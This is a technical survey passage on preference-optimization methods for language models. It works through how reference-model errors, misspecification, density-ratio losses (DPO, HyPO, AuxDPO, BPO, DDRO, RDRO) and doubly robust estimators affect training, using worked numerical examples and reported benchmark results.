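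If the classifier captures only half of the log-scale difference between the groups, the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 instead of 0. A developer with enough new labels to estimate the ratio well might do better to train on them directly. The weights are most useful when the groups differ in a simple way, such as a preference for shorter answers, because a small relabelled sample is enough to estimate the difference and the old labels can supply the rest.

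## Errors in the reference model inside DPO

The reference policy in DPO is part of the implicit reward, so a flexible policy learns any error in it along with the preferences. By contrast, an importance weight that doesn't depend on the label can be badly wrong without changing a flexible model's answer.

### What DPO learns from a wrong reference

Write π_ref for the reference the developer intended and π̂_ref for the one that training actually uses. With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap of every pair equals the true one:

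β log( π(y₁)/π̂_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂)/π̂_ref(y₂) ) = r(y₁) − r(y₂)

The solution is the same formula as before with the wrong reference in it, π(y|x) ∝ π̂_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). The odds between two responses are therefore

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = (intended odds) × ( π̂_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) / ( π̂_ref(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) )

The error factor doesn't contain β, so if the reference understates the odds of one response against another by a factor of two, the trained policy does too, however strong the KL penalty is.

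In the running example, the reference assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C. Suppose the training code uses 0.1 for C and the right values for A and B. The three values no longer sum to 1, but the loss depends only on their ratios. With β = 1, C's probability in the trained policy falls from 0.53 to 0.36, and B replaces C as the most likely response.

| β | Odds of C against B, correct reference | Same odds, C halved | Probability of C, correct reference | Same probability, C halved | Average reward lost |
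|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36.4 | 18.2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The wrong reference always halves the odds of C, but the resulting loss in reward varies a lot with β. When β is small, the policy puts nearly all its probability on C with either reference. Using the wrong reference has the same effect as using the right one and lowering C's reward by β log 2, which is 0.17 at β = 0.25 and 3.5 at β = 5.

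These errors can be large on long text, because per-token errors in the reference model's log-probabilities add up, as they do in importance weights. Any error that is the same for both responses cancels out.

### When a reference can be wrong

The policy π̂_ref · exp(r/β)/Z exactly solves the KL-regularized objective with π̂_ref as its reference. If the developer chose π̂_ref only as an anchor for the policy to stay close to, it has no estimation error, because it isn't meant to equal any other distribution. It could still be a poor choice of anchor.

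The data policy doesn't appear in the solution either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label depends on the two responses and not on who wrote them. Pairs from UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models can therefore train a policy with any reference, at least in the limit of unlimited data and full coverage. (Data like Olmo 3's, where the source of a response determines its label, are an exception.)

There are still two reasons to want the reference to match the data policy. First, the data may not cover every response. If the data policy produces only A and B, the pairs determine the odds between A and B, but the DPO loss is the same whatever probability the trained policy gives C. With a reference that rarely produces C, training at least starts from a policy that mostly produces labeled responses. Second, some analyses define the goal in terms of the data policy. Xu and colleagues use "reference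 policy" for whatever produced the responses, and measure a trained policy by how often its answers beat that policy's. Under that definition, any other reference is misspecified.

A developer without access to the data policy may follow Rafailov and colleagues and fine-tune a reference on the preferred responses. The preferences then affect the trained policy twice, through the reference and through the loss. In the running example, the fine-tuned reference would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. DPO with β = 1 then gives 0.10, 0.26 and 0.64, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 when the data policy is the reference.

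This error isn't obviously harmful. The average reward rises from 1.35 to 1.54, about what a developer would get by keeping the data policy as the reference and lowering β to 0.74. But the policy ends up further from the data than you would expect from the stated β. A reference that has memorized the preferred responses would also assign too much probability to those exact strings, and so would the policy trained with it.

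### A bound on the lost reward

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much average reward DPO loses compared with the policy that maximizes reward outright. Leaving out constants, it is

e^(−c/β) + (1/β) · √(v/n) + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖

The exponential term comes from the KL penalty, which leaves some probability on responses that aren't the best. In this term, c is the smallest reward gap between the best response and the runner-up. The middle term is the sampling error with n pairs and a policy class of complexity v. The last term is linear in the size of the reference error, so halving the error halves the term, but more data doesn't shrink it.

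This term has no β because the factor cancels in the proof. An error in the log reference changes the learned reward by β times that error, and turning rewards back into a policy divides by β.

For PPO, the corresponding bound contains the error of the reward model instead. DPO avoids one source of error and takes on another. (The doubly robust method from the same paper has a bound that contains only the product of the two.)

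The assumptions behind the DPO bound are strong:

- The policy class can represent the true reward, which is bounded.
- For every prompt, the best response leads the runner-up by at least c.
- Both the true and the assumed reference give every response a probability of at least some fixed ε.

The last assumption, that every response has probability at least ε, is unrealistic for text. Probabilities sum to 1, so a prompt could have at most 1/ε responses, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁴ responses of just three tokens. The full version of the bound divides the reference term by ε. DPO's bound also uses a stricter measure of reference error than the doubly robust bound, so comparing them directly is a little unfair.

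The bound can also be loose. By the formula above, a flexible policy with unlimited data converges on the best response as β shrinks, with any reference that gives that response some probability. At β = 0.25 in the table, a twofold error causes a loss of only 0.03. So the bound describes how a reference error can affect the result, but doesn't prove that the loss must be as large as the bound allows. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing β to make the exponential term negligible, but their printed formula makes β grow with log n, when it needs to shrink like 1/log n.

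Xu and colleagues' evidence from real training is suggestive at best. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO did much worse than the doubly robust method when both used a reference model fine-tuned on a similar but different dataset. They think this mismatch probably contributed to DPO's poor result, but they didn't run DPO with a matched reference on the same task, so we don't know how much it contributed.

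### Pairs on which the reference favors the rejected response

A reference can also be unhelpful on particular pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs for which the reference makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ( β(Δ − Δ_ref) ), where Δ is the policy's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference. The gradient of this loss is proportional to σ( −β(Δ − Δ_ref) ).

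In Yuan and colleagues' example, β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. The policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But its Δ is already 2 nats above the reference's, so the factor in the gradient has dropped to 0.12. They call this premature satisfaction.

Their fix, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). (An unrelated 2024 method has the same name.) In the example, the factor rises to σ(1) = 0.73, about six times as large. If the reference already favors the preferred response, the loss is the same as DPO's.

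On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs had a negative Δ_ref even when the reference was a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through preference training. Weaker references produced more such pairs, so a better reference helps but still leaves many of them.

These pairs may not be evidence of an error in the reference model. Yuan and colleagues use log-probabilities of whole responses, which fall with length. At 0.5 nats per token, an extra 50 tokens lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 25 nats relative to the rejected one, however accurate the reference model is. The KL-regularized objective also does not require every preferred response to become more likely than every rejected one. In the running example, the reference model assigns higher probability to the worse response in all three pairs, yet DPO with β = 1 still finds the exact solution of the objective.

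HyPO ignores Δ_ref when C beats A, where it is −0.92, but keeps it when A beats C, where it is +0.92. The effective reference therefore depends on the label, so HyPO's solution no longer has the form π_ref · exp(r/β). In the running example, minimizing the HyPO loss gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.10, 0.25 and 0.65. Dropping the reference would give 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so HyPO is nearly reference-free on pairs like these.

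In a comparison with identical settings, the fix increased the share of held-out pairs on which the policy made the preferred response more likely, from 55.9% to 60.4%. HyPO's answers also beat DPO's 55.9% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0. The main result is a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO across four models and two benchmarks, but that version also uses a stronger reference, already trained with the reference-free method SimPO, and requires an extra constant margin on every pair. An ablation on two Llama 3 8B models separates the effects of these changes. The table averages their raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

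| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 32.1% |
| HyPO's fix alone | 36.8% |
| Fix and extra margin | 36.9% |
| Fix and stronger reference | 39.6% |
| All three | 41.0% |

The fix accounts for a little over half of the gain. The ablation doesn't include ordinary DPO with the stronger reference, which would show how much that reference helps alone. Trust-region DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference during training, also beat DPO in all four of Yuan and colleagues' main settings. On the Llama 3 base model, its length-controlled win rate was 31.8%, compared with 24.3% for DPO and 34.7% for the full version of HyPO. So the choice of reference matters in practice even when no reference is incorrect. In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues report a similar problem in image models, which adapt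 less well from the same amount of data when the reference is further from the target style.

The fix makes training more vulnerable to noisy labels. If an annotator has picked the worse answer and the reference model correctly gives the better one a higher probability, DPO's updates soon shrink, while HyPO keeps pushing the policy toward the worse answer. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

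### When the policy cannot represent the reward

All the exact solutions so far assume a policy that can give any probability to any response. Real models can't. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO in general minimizes

Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL( true label probabilities ‖ the policy's label probabilities )

over the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, where n is the number of times each pair appears. As with the weights on the one-parameter reward model earlier, the counts matter only if none of those implicit rewards matches the true reward. In DPO the resulting compromise is the trained policy itself, even when the reference is exactly right.

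Their counterexample has one prompt, three responses and one parameter, θ. The policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so raising B's probability always lowers C's. The reference is uniform (θ = 0). Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are 0, βθ and −βθ. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, which are equivalent to those in the running example.

No value of θ fits all three pairs. The AB pairs fit best at βθ = 1, the AC pairs at βθ = −2 and the BC pairs at βθ = −0.5. If AB pairs dominate the data, the fitted θ is positive, which raises the probability of B and lowers that of C, even though C is the best response. The table shows the results for β = 1 with unlimited, correctly generated labels.

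| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% AB pairs | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| DPO, 90% AC pairs | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.63 |
| DPO, 90% BC pairs | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Best in class for the KL objective | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

With 90% AB pairs, the average reward ends up below where training started. The pairs are labelled correctly, since annotators do prefer B to A, but this policy can fit that preference only by taking probability away from C. With 90% AC pairs, the policy moves further from the reference than the gain in reward justifies, given the penalty.

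More data or a better optimizer wouldn't prevent this failure. It occurs even though the example meets the coverage condition of Song and colleagues, because the reference is uniform and no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not have lowered the reward, because it evaluates the policy's own responses instead of fitting the pairs in the dataset. This advantage depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy.

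Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The offsets take up the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. Left free, they could explain all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing, so AuxDPO requires

E_ref[ δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

When β is large and the policy stays near the reference, adding to the reward an offset that satisfies this condition doesn't change which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, the derivatives of log π_ref for A, B and C are 0, 1 and −1, so B and C must have the same offset. Setting that offset to 1.5 and βθ to −0.5 reproduces the rewards 0, 1 and 2. AuxDPO reaches this solution whatever the pair counts are, so it always raises the probability of C.

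At β = 1, that gives C a probability of 0.51, below the KL objective's optimum of 0.66. The guarantee covers only large β, where the two answers converge, but DPO runs often use a β of 0.1 or lower.

The theory and the method differ further for large language models. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) argues, surely correctly, that a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters can't express every reward function over all possible prompts and responses. But a dataset contains far fewer responses than the model has parameters, so their gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly on the dataset. The version for large models departs from the method in the proof by applying the condition as a soft penalty within each batch and adding a term to stop the offsets from shrinking to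 zero.

AuxDPO's measured gains are nonetheless large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct answer preferred to a wrong one, it scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. They also trained a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model ranks the better response higher. DPO lowered its accuracy by 8% relative to its starting point, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

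If misspecification explains AuxDPO's advantage over DPO, the advantage should be greatest when training can change only a few parameters. Gopalan and colleagues found that AuxDPO was clearly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer, or a small set of added weights in that layer. But it also helped when they trained the whole model, where misspecification should matter least. One possible reason is that the offsets absorb pairs that are mislabelled or hard to fit, which would help even a very flexible policy. Training DPO with freely adjustable offsets and an ordinary penalty on their size would test this. AuxDPO is meant to recover the two-stage RLHF solution, so comparing the two would also be useful, but the reported tests compare AuxDPO only with DPO and two other direct methods.

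## Training objectives that fit a density ratio directly

The odds that a preference label would be reversed are a density ratio, and a training loss can fit the policy to those odds. This needs no separate estimate of the data policy, but any error in the fitted ratio is also an error in the trained model.

### DPO as logistic ratio estimation

For a pair with the label y⁺ over y⁻, let R* be the true odds of the opposite label. The policy's version of those odds is

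R = ( π(y⁻|x) · π_ref(y⁺|x) / ( π(y⁺|x) · π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )^β = e^(−g)

where g is the gap in implicit reward. Kim and colleagues minimize a Bregman divergence between R* and R, averaged over the labelled pairs. With h as the convex function that defines the divergence, the importance-weighting identity again removes the unknown ratio, by turning the average of h′(R) · R* into an average of h′(R) over opposite labels. Swapping the two responses turns R into 1/R, which leaves the loss

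h′(R) · R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

Each pair therefore serves as a sample from both distributions in the ratio.

To recover DPO, let h be half the function given earlier for the logistic classifier, so that h′(R) = ½ log( R/(1 + R) ). The first two terms of the loss then add up to ½ log(1 + R), and the third also equals ½ log(1 + R). The full loss is therefore log(1 + R) = log(1 + e^(−g)) = −log σ(g), which is the DPO loss.

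Kim and colleagues call this family of losses Bregman preference optimization (BPO). KLIEP's divergence gives the loss R + log R, and LSIF's gives R² − 2/R plus a constant. With unlimited data, a flexible policy and every pair covered, all these losses have the same minimum as DPO, and that minimum includes any error from the reference policy. Even then, none of them can represent cyclic preferences.

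### Which pairs dominate the gradient

The choice of h changes how steeply each pair's loss varies with the reward gap. Kim and colleagues add a version of Basu's power divergence with exponent λ, rescaled so that this slope matches DPO's at the start of training, when every gap is 0. The table applies the same scaling to every row.

| Loss | Correct order, gap of 3 | Gap of 0 | Wrong order, gap of 3 |
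|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| KLIEP (λ = 0) | 0.26 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Rescaled Basu, λ = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| LSIF (λ = 1) | 5.0 | 0.5 | 101 |

The DPO gradient on a pair is close to zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The LSIF gradient on that pair is ten times larger than on one the policy does not yet rank either way. This does no harm when each pair has many labels, because the occasional opposite label produces an even larger gradient in the other direction. With one label per pair, there is no opposing gradient. The KLIEP loss on a single pair is e^(−g) − g, which decreases without bound as the gap g grows, and the LSIF loss does so exponentially. The DPO loss also keeps decreasing, but only toward zero and with a vanishing gradient.

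The choice of h also affects the compromise when a model can't fit every pair. In the one-parameter reward model with true rewards 0, 2 and 1, the fitted t is 0.64 with the logistic loss, 0.62 with KLIEP and 0.58 with LSIF. Reweighting the pairs changes t much more.

Kim and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. The win rate was 48.5% with either DPO or KLIEP, 50.5% with LSIF and 57.0% with the rescaled Basu loss, which also gave more varied answers than DPO. These rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test prompts, so the 8.5-point gain over DPO is probably about 17 prompts. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 47.0% with DPO to 61.0% with the rescaled Basu loss.

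The best-known result for BPO is a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Llama 3 8B. That run applied the BPO loss to SimPO, which has no reference policy. SimPO alone scored 53.7%, so the new loss added 2.2 points. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) later compared BPO with DPO on six tests of knowledge and reasoning and found BPO slightly behind, averaging 58.3% to DPO's 59.3% for Mistral 7B and 65.7% to 66.2% for Llama 3 8B. Those tests don't measure preference directly, but the results give a reason to doubt that changing the divergence helps in general.

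*BSO* shows how easily strong weighting can become excessive. It applies the same losses to safety data, with an extra factor of e^C in R when the preferred response is safe and the other isn't. The best settings in its tests were C = 30 and λ = 0.2. At those settings, the published formula gives such a pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair whose responses are equally safe. Gradient clipping or the optimizer's own rescaling must therefore be greatly limiting the updates. With λ between 0.6 and 1, both helpfulness and safety collapsed. The logistic version avoids this problem because its weight can't exceed 1. In any version, though, consistently mislabelling one response's safety shifts its log-odds in the target policy by C/β, or 300 nats if β is 0.1.

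### Learning the distribution of preferred responses

Higuchi and Suzuki do without pairs and without the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), takes one set of preferred responses, from a distribution p⁺, and one set of unpreferred responses, from p⁻. The goal is a policy equal to p⁺. They assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two:

π_ref = α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻

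This is true if the reference generated all the responses and annotators approved the same share α of them for every prompt. It is also true in the running example if the data policy is the reference and each pair contributes both its winner and its loser. The winners' probabilities (0.35, 0.34 and 0.30) and the losers' (0.65, 0.26 and 0.10) average to the reference's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so α = ½.

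Solving the mixture for p⁻ and dividing by p⁺ gives p⁻/p⁺ = (π_ref/p⁺ − α)/(1 − α). DDRO puts the policy in place of p⁺ to get a model of this ratio,

D = ( π_ref/π − α ) / ( 1 − α )

and fits it with the logistic loss, which is the average of log(1 + D) over the preferred responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/D) over the unpreferred ones. If D is correct everywhere, π equals p⁺.

A density ratio is never negative, but D is negative whenever π exceeds π_ref/α. If the policy's probabilities have reached 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio for C is (0.4 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.2, and the loss on an unpreferred C contains the logarithm of −4. This limit is very tight for long text. With α = ½, the policy may at most double the probability of a response, and an average log-probability increase of only 0.0014 nats per token doubles the probability of a 500-token response.

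What happens if α is wrong? Matching the true ratio everywhere would then require

π = π_ref · p⁺ / ( α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻ )

with the wrong α on the right-hand side. In the example, α = 0.3 gives 0.32, 0.36 and 0.38, which add up to 1.06. No policy can have those probabilities, so training settles on a compromise that is no longer p⁺.

The same formula applies when the reference model didn't generate the data. The denominator is still the mixture that the labelled responses came from, so it no longer cancels π_ref. If the reference makes a response twice as likely as that mixture does, the response comes out twice as likely as it should be, before rescaling. Reference errors have the same effect in DPO. Higuchi and Suzuki's experiments have this mismatch because they trained Pythia and LLaMA models on UltraFeedback.

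The share of good responses also varies between prompts. If annotators approve most answers to easy questions and few to hard ones, easy questions are overrepresented in the preferred set. The ratio between the two sets then partly measures question difficulty, and the loss favors raising the probability of every answer to an easy question at once, which is impossible.

### Gradient spikes and their repair

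Higuchi and Suzuki found that the original loss produced sudden spikes in the gradient. A table of gradient weights in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. With α = ½, the loss pushes every preferred response up with a weight of 1 and every unpreferred response down with a weight of u/(2 − u), where u = π/π_ref. The second weight is 1 at the start of training, but it rises to 19 at u = 1.9 and 199 at u = 1.99. An unpreferred response can reach such values of u if it resembles preferred ones, because raising their probabilities also raises its own.

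These separate weights have an advantage over DPO, which weights the two responses in a pair equally. When the responses are similar, lowering the rejected one's probability in DPO can also lower the preferred one's. In DDRO, the weight on lowering an unpreferred response shrinks once that response is less likely than under the reference, reaching ⅓ at u = 0.5, while the weight on raising a preferred response stays at 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that losses with separate weights lowered the preferred response's probability less often. They also put BPO in this group, but its loss depends only on R, so its two weights are always equal, as in DPO.

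To remove the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki apply the function log σ to the loss on each response, which flattens large losses but also moves the minimum. In the running example, with α = ½ and negative ratios ruled out, the stabilized loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.13, 0.47 and 0.40, whereas p⁺ is 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30. B becomes the most likely response, although C is the best. The average reward is still higher than under p⁺ (1.27 against 0.95), so the change doesn't necessarily reduce quality, but the consistency theorem no longer applies.

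The objective as written also has a KL penalty, which might have kept the policy close to the reference. Higuchi and Suzuki left this penalty out of the gradient for stability, so it had no effect on training.

On UltraFeedback pairs, DDRO scored 4 to 8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval for all four models, and about the same on four other benchmarks. This is impressive because DDRO ignored which responses were paired. On unpaired data, the DDRO paper compares the method with KTO, an earlier method that also learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The paper describes KTO as slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, but KTO led by 13 to 15 points for every model.

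### A bounded target

*Relative Density Ratio Optimization* keeps the mixture assumption and fits a different ratio. The method, RDRO, turns the fraction over and puts the mixture in the denominator:

p⁺/π_ref = p⁺ / ( α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻ )

This is a relative density ratio, so it can't exceed 1/α. Its model is simply u = π/π_ref, which is positive for any policy. With T = log u, the logistic loss is

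- (1 + α) log(1 + e^T) − T on a preferred response,
- (1 − α) log(1 + e^T) on an unpreferred response.

The corresponding gradient weights are (1 + α)σ(T) − 1 and (1 − α)σ(T), and neither exceeds 1 in absolute value. For a preferred response, the weight reaches zero at u = 1/α and then changes sign, so the loss pulls the probability back down if it overshoots. RDRO doesn't need the log σ repair, and it keeps the guarantee that the policy converges to p⁺ if the mixture assumption is true.

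A wrong α acts like a wrong penalty strength. In the running example, where the true α is 0.5, the fitted policy has an average reward of about 1.05 with α = 0.3, 0.95 with α = 0.5 and 0.85 with α = 0.7. A smaller α lets the policy move further from the reference, which raises the average reward in this example.

The NTT researchers trained four Qwen and Llama models on the UltraFeedback helpfulness data with three random seeds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo.

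| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| DDRO, stabilized | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |

On a second dataset, where every prompt had both a preferred and an unpreferred response, RDRO and DDRO performed about equally. DPO and SimPO, which could use the pairing, did better than RDRO on both Qwen models (12.4% for DPO and 8.8% for RDRO on Qwen 3B) and worse on both Llama models. Model family seems to matter more than size, since the ranking differs between Qwen 3B and Llama 3B, which are about the same size. The paper describes RDRO as competitive on the larger models.

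KTO does much worse in the NTT team's tests than in Higuchi and Suzuki's. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO with a learning rate ten times that of DDRO, while the NTT team used the same rate for every method. The two studies also used different base models and judges, but the difference in learning rates alone could plausibly change the ranking.

During training, RDRO's gradients were larger than those of the stabilized DDRO but didn't spike. DDRO moved much further from the reference on both kinds of response, which is consistent with its shifted minimum. The results varied little with α, which is reassuring for users, although these data violate the mixture assumption at any α.

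### Ratios per token and per turn

All of these losses use the ratio for a whole response, and the log of that ratio adds up the errors of hundreds of tokens. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen et al.) applies the BPO loss at each token position and averages the results, so a large log-ratio at one token no longer changes the gradient weight of all the others.

The change requires estimating a correction to the ratio at each position. DPO's normalizing term Z cancels because both responses follow the same prompt, but the tenth tokens of the two responses, for example, follow different text. The correction equals Z after the rejected text divided by Z after the preferred text. One version of the method predicts log Z with a small extra network, and the other uses KL divergences between the reference and the current policy. If the estimated log correction is too high by 0.01 at every position, the error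 in the learned log-ratio between two 500-token responses can add up to 5 nats. The method also assumes that the label for the whole response applies to each step, and it ignores tokens beyond the end of the shorter response.

On the six benchmarks mentioned earlier, the token-level method averaged about 70.4% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 66.2% for DPO and 67.9% for the best other token-level method. The two ways of estimating the correction scored within 0.3 points of each other on both models. This suggests that the choice between them matters little, although both could have the same error.

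Agents that use tools produce even longer sequences of many turns. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* raises each turn's ratio to a power ω before multiplying the ratios together, with a larger ω for turns that the reference model found improbable. This multiplies any error in a turn's log-ratio by ω, so errors in improbable turns are amplified most. The derivation also sets the target policy's probability of each preferred turn to about 1, which leaves a factor of π_ref^(1−ω) in the loss for every such turn. For a 100-token turn at 0.5 nats per token, ω = 1.1 makes this factor e⁵ ≈ 150, and the factors for successive turns multiply.

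In household tasks with unfamiliar objects or goals, Qwen2.5 7B averaged a reward of 90.1 (standard deviation 0.5) with the turn weights and 89.3 (standard deviation 1.0) without them, over five seeds. A DPO-based method scored 86.6, so most of the improvement over it came from the ratio loss rather than the turn weights.

### Consistency and real sample sizes

With unlimited data, a consistent method recovers its target distribution, but that may not be the policy a developer wants. When both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference policy, p⁺ is the distribution of the response an annotator picks. In the running example, its average reward is 0.95, compared with 0.7 for the reference and 1.35 for the DPO solution with β = 1. Since no response is more than twice as likely under p⁺ as under the reference, the KL divergence of p⁺ from the reference can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

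Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses also converges to p⁺, and it doesn't need a density ratio, α, a reference model or a preference model. The ratio losses are therefore worth using only if the unpreferred responses let them reach p⁺ with less data, and a proof of consistency doesn't show that they do.

Higuchi and Suzuki argue against the Bradley–Terry model mainly by pointing to cyclic preferences. In their example, three responses form a cycle, each beating the next equally often. If the data are sampled from a uniform reference, every response wins half of its comparisons, so p⁺, the distribution DDRO targets, is uniform. DPO fits equal rewards to all three responses, so it also returns the uniform distribution. A cycle alone therefore doesn't make DPO's answer wrong by DDRO's standard, though the two methods can differ when the reference isn't uniform.

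For finite samples, Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the average squared difference between π and p⁺ is at most a misspecification term plus a constant times 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller dataset. At this rate, halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as much data. The constant contains 1/m², where m is the smallest positive probability that p⁺ gives to any response. A 500-token response at 0.5 nats per token has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so 1/m² is at least 10²¹⁷, and the bound is too large to be informative at any feasible sample size.

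RDRO's bound has the same rate but replaces the part of the constant containing 1/m² with one proportional to 1/α. This improves the bound for short answers with few alternatives, but it is of little use for long ones. If every policy gives a long response a probability near 10⁻¹⁰⁹, the squared difference between two such probabilities is negligible even before training. Both proofs also appear to omit a factor, because they measure how sensitive the loss is to the ratio but then use the complexity of the policy's probabilities instead of the ratio's complexity. Correcting this would multiply the sampling error by as much as one over the smallest reference probability, which would make the constant huge again.

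In datasets of realistic size, most long responses appear only once, with one label. The table compares the target with the behavior of a network flexible enough to fit each label separately.

| Loss | Running example with unlimited data | One label per response or pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | Reward gap grows, ever more slowly |
| BPO with LSIF, β = 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | Reward gap grows, ever faster |
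| DDRO, original | 0.35, 0.34, 0.30 | Preferred response passes the valid limit |
| DDRO, stabilized | 0.13, 0.47, 0.40 | Preferred response passes the valid limit |
| RDRO | 0.35, 0.34, 0.30 | Preferred response stops at twice the reference |

Only RDRO has a finite stopping point for the preferred responses, and even it keeps lowering the probabilities of the unpreferred ones, though with a shrinking gradient. In the other methods, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data determine how far the policy moves. The DDRO and RDRO experiments used a single pass, so their results depend on those settings at least as much as on the target that the theorems describe.

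## Doubly robust objectives that pair the ratio with a preference model

An error in an importance weight does less harm when the weight multiplies a small number. Doubly robust methods therefore use a preference model to predict each label and apply the weight only to the difference between the label and the prediction. In large samples, the result is correct if either the weights or the preference model is correct.

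### Predicting first and correcting afterwards

Doubly robust estimation comes from causal inference. Suppose doctors gave a new drug mostly to patients with mild symptoms, and a researcher wants to know the recovery rate if everyone took it. The researcher could fit a model that predicts recovery from a patient's condition and average its predictions over all patients. Or the researcher could weight each treated patient by one over their chance of treatment, so that a severe case with a 25% chance counts four times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says these methods fail in complementary ways, the first through errors in the model and the second through noisy weights. A doubly robust estimate starts with the average prediction and adds the weighted prediction errors of the treated patients.

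Xu and colleagues apply this to preference data. They score a policy by its total preference, the probability that its response beats one from the data policy μ. This definition doesn't need a hidden reward, so it also covers cyclic preferences. Write g(y, y′) for the true probability that y beats y′, and ĝ for a fitted preference model.

Every labelled pair can be read from the side of either response. Let y be the response on that side, y′ its opponent, and z the label, which is 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. The direct estimate replaces y with new responses ỹ from the current policy π and averages the predictions

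E_{ỹ∼π}[ ĝ(ỹ, y′) ]

over both sides of every pair. The importance-sampling estimate averages ŵ(y) · z instead, where ŵ = π/μ̂ is the estimated weight. It uses the winner's ratio alone, which would distort a reward model but is correct for estimating a win rate. The doubly robust estimate averages

E_{ỹ∼π}[ ĝ(ỹ, y′) ] + ŵ(y) · ( z − ĝ(y, y′) )

In the running example, the current policy's total preference is 0.622. Suppose the preference model has swapped B and C, so its rewards are 0, 2 and 1. The weights either are exact (0.4, 1 and 2.5) or come from the classifier that can't distinguish B from C (0.4, 1.6 and 1.6).

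| Preference model | Weights | Direct | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exact | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Swaps B and C | Exact | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Correct | Confuse B and C | 0.622 | 0.587 | 0.622 |
| Swaps B and C | Confuse B and C | 0.562 | 0.587 | 0.553 |

When the preference model is wrong but the weights are exact, the residuals correct the prediction. The model predicts that C beats the data policy's responses 55% of the time, but the actual rate is 76%. Since the current policy writes C half the time, this adds 0.107 to the estimate. The model overestimates B's win rate, which subtracts 0.050, and a small error on A adds 0.003. Together these corrections raise the estimate from 0.562 to 0.622. When the preference model and the weights are both wrong, the doubly robust estimate is worse than either of the simpler estimates.

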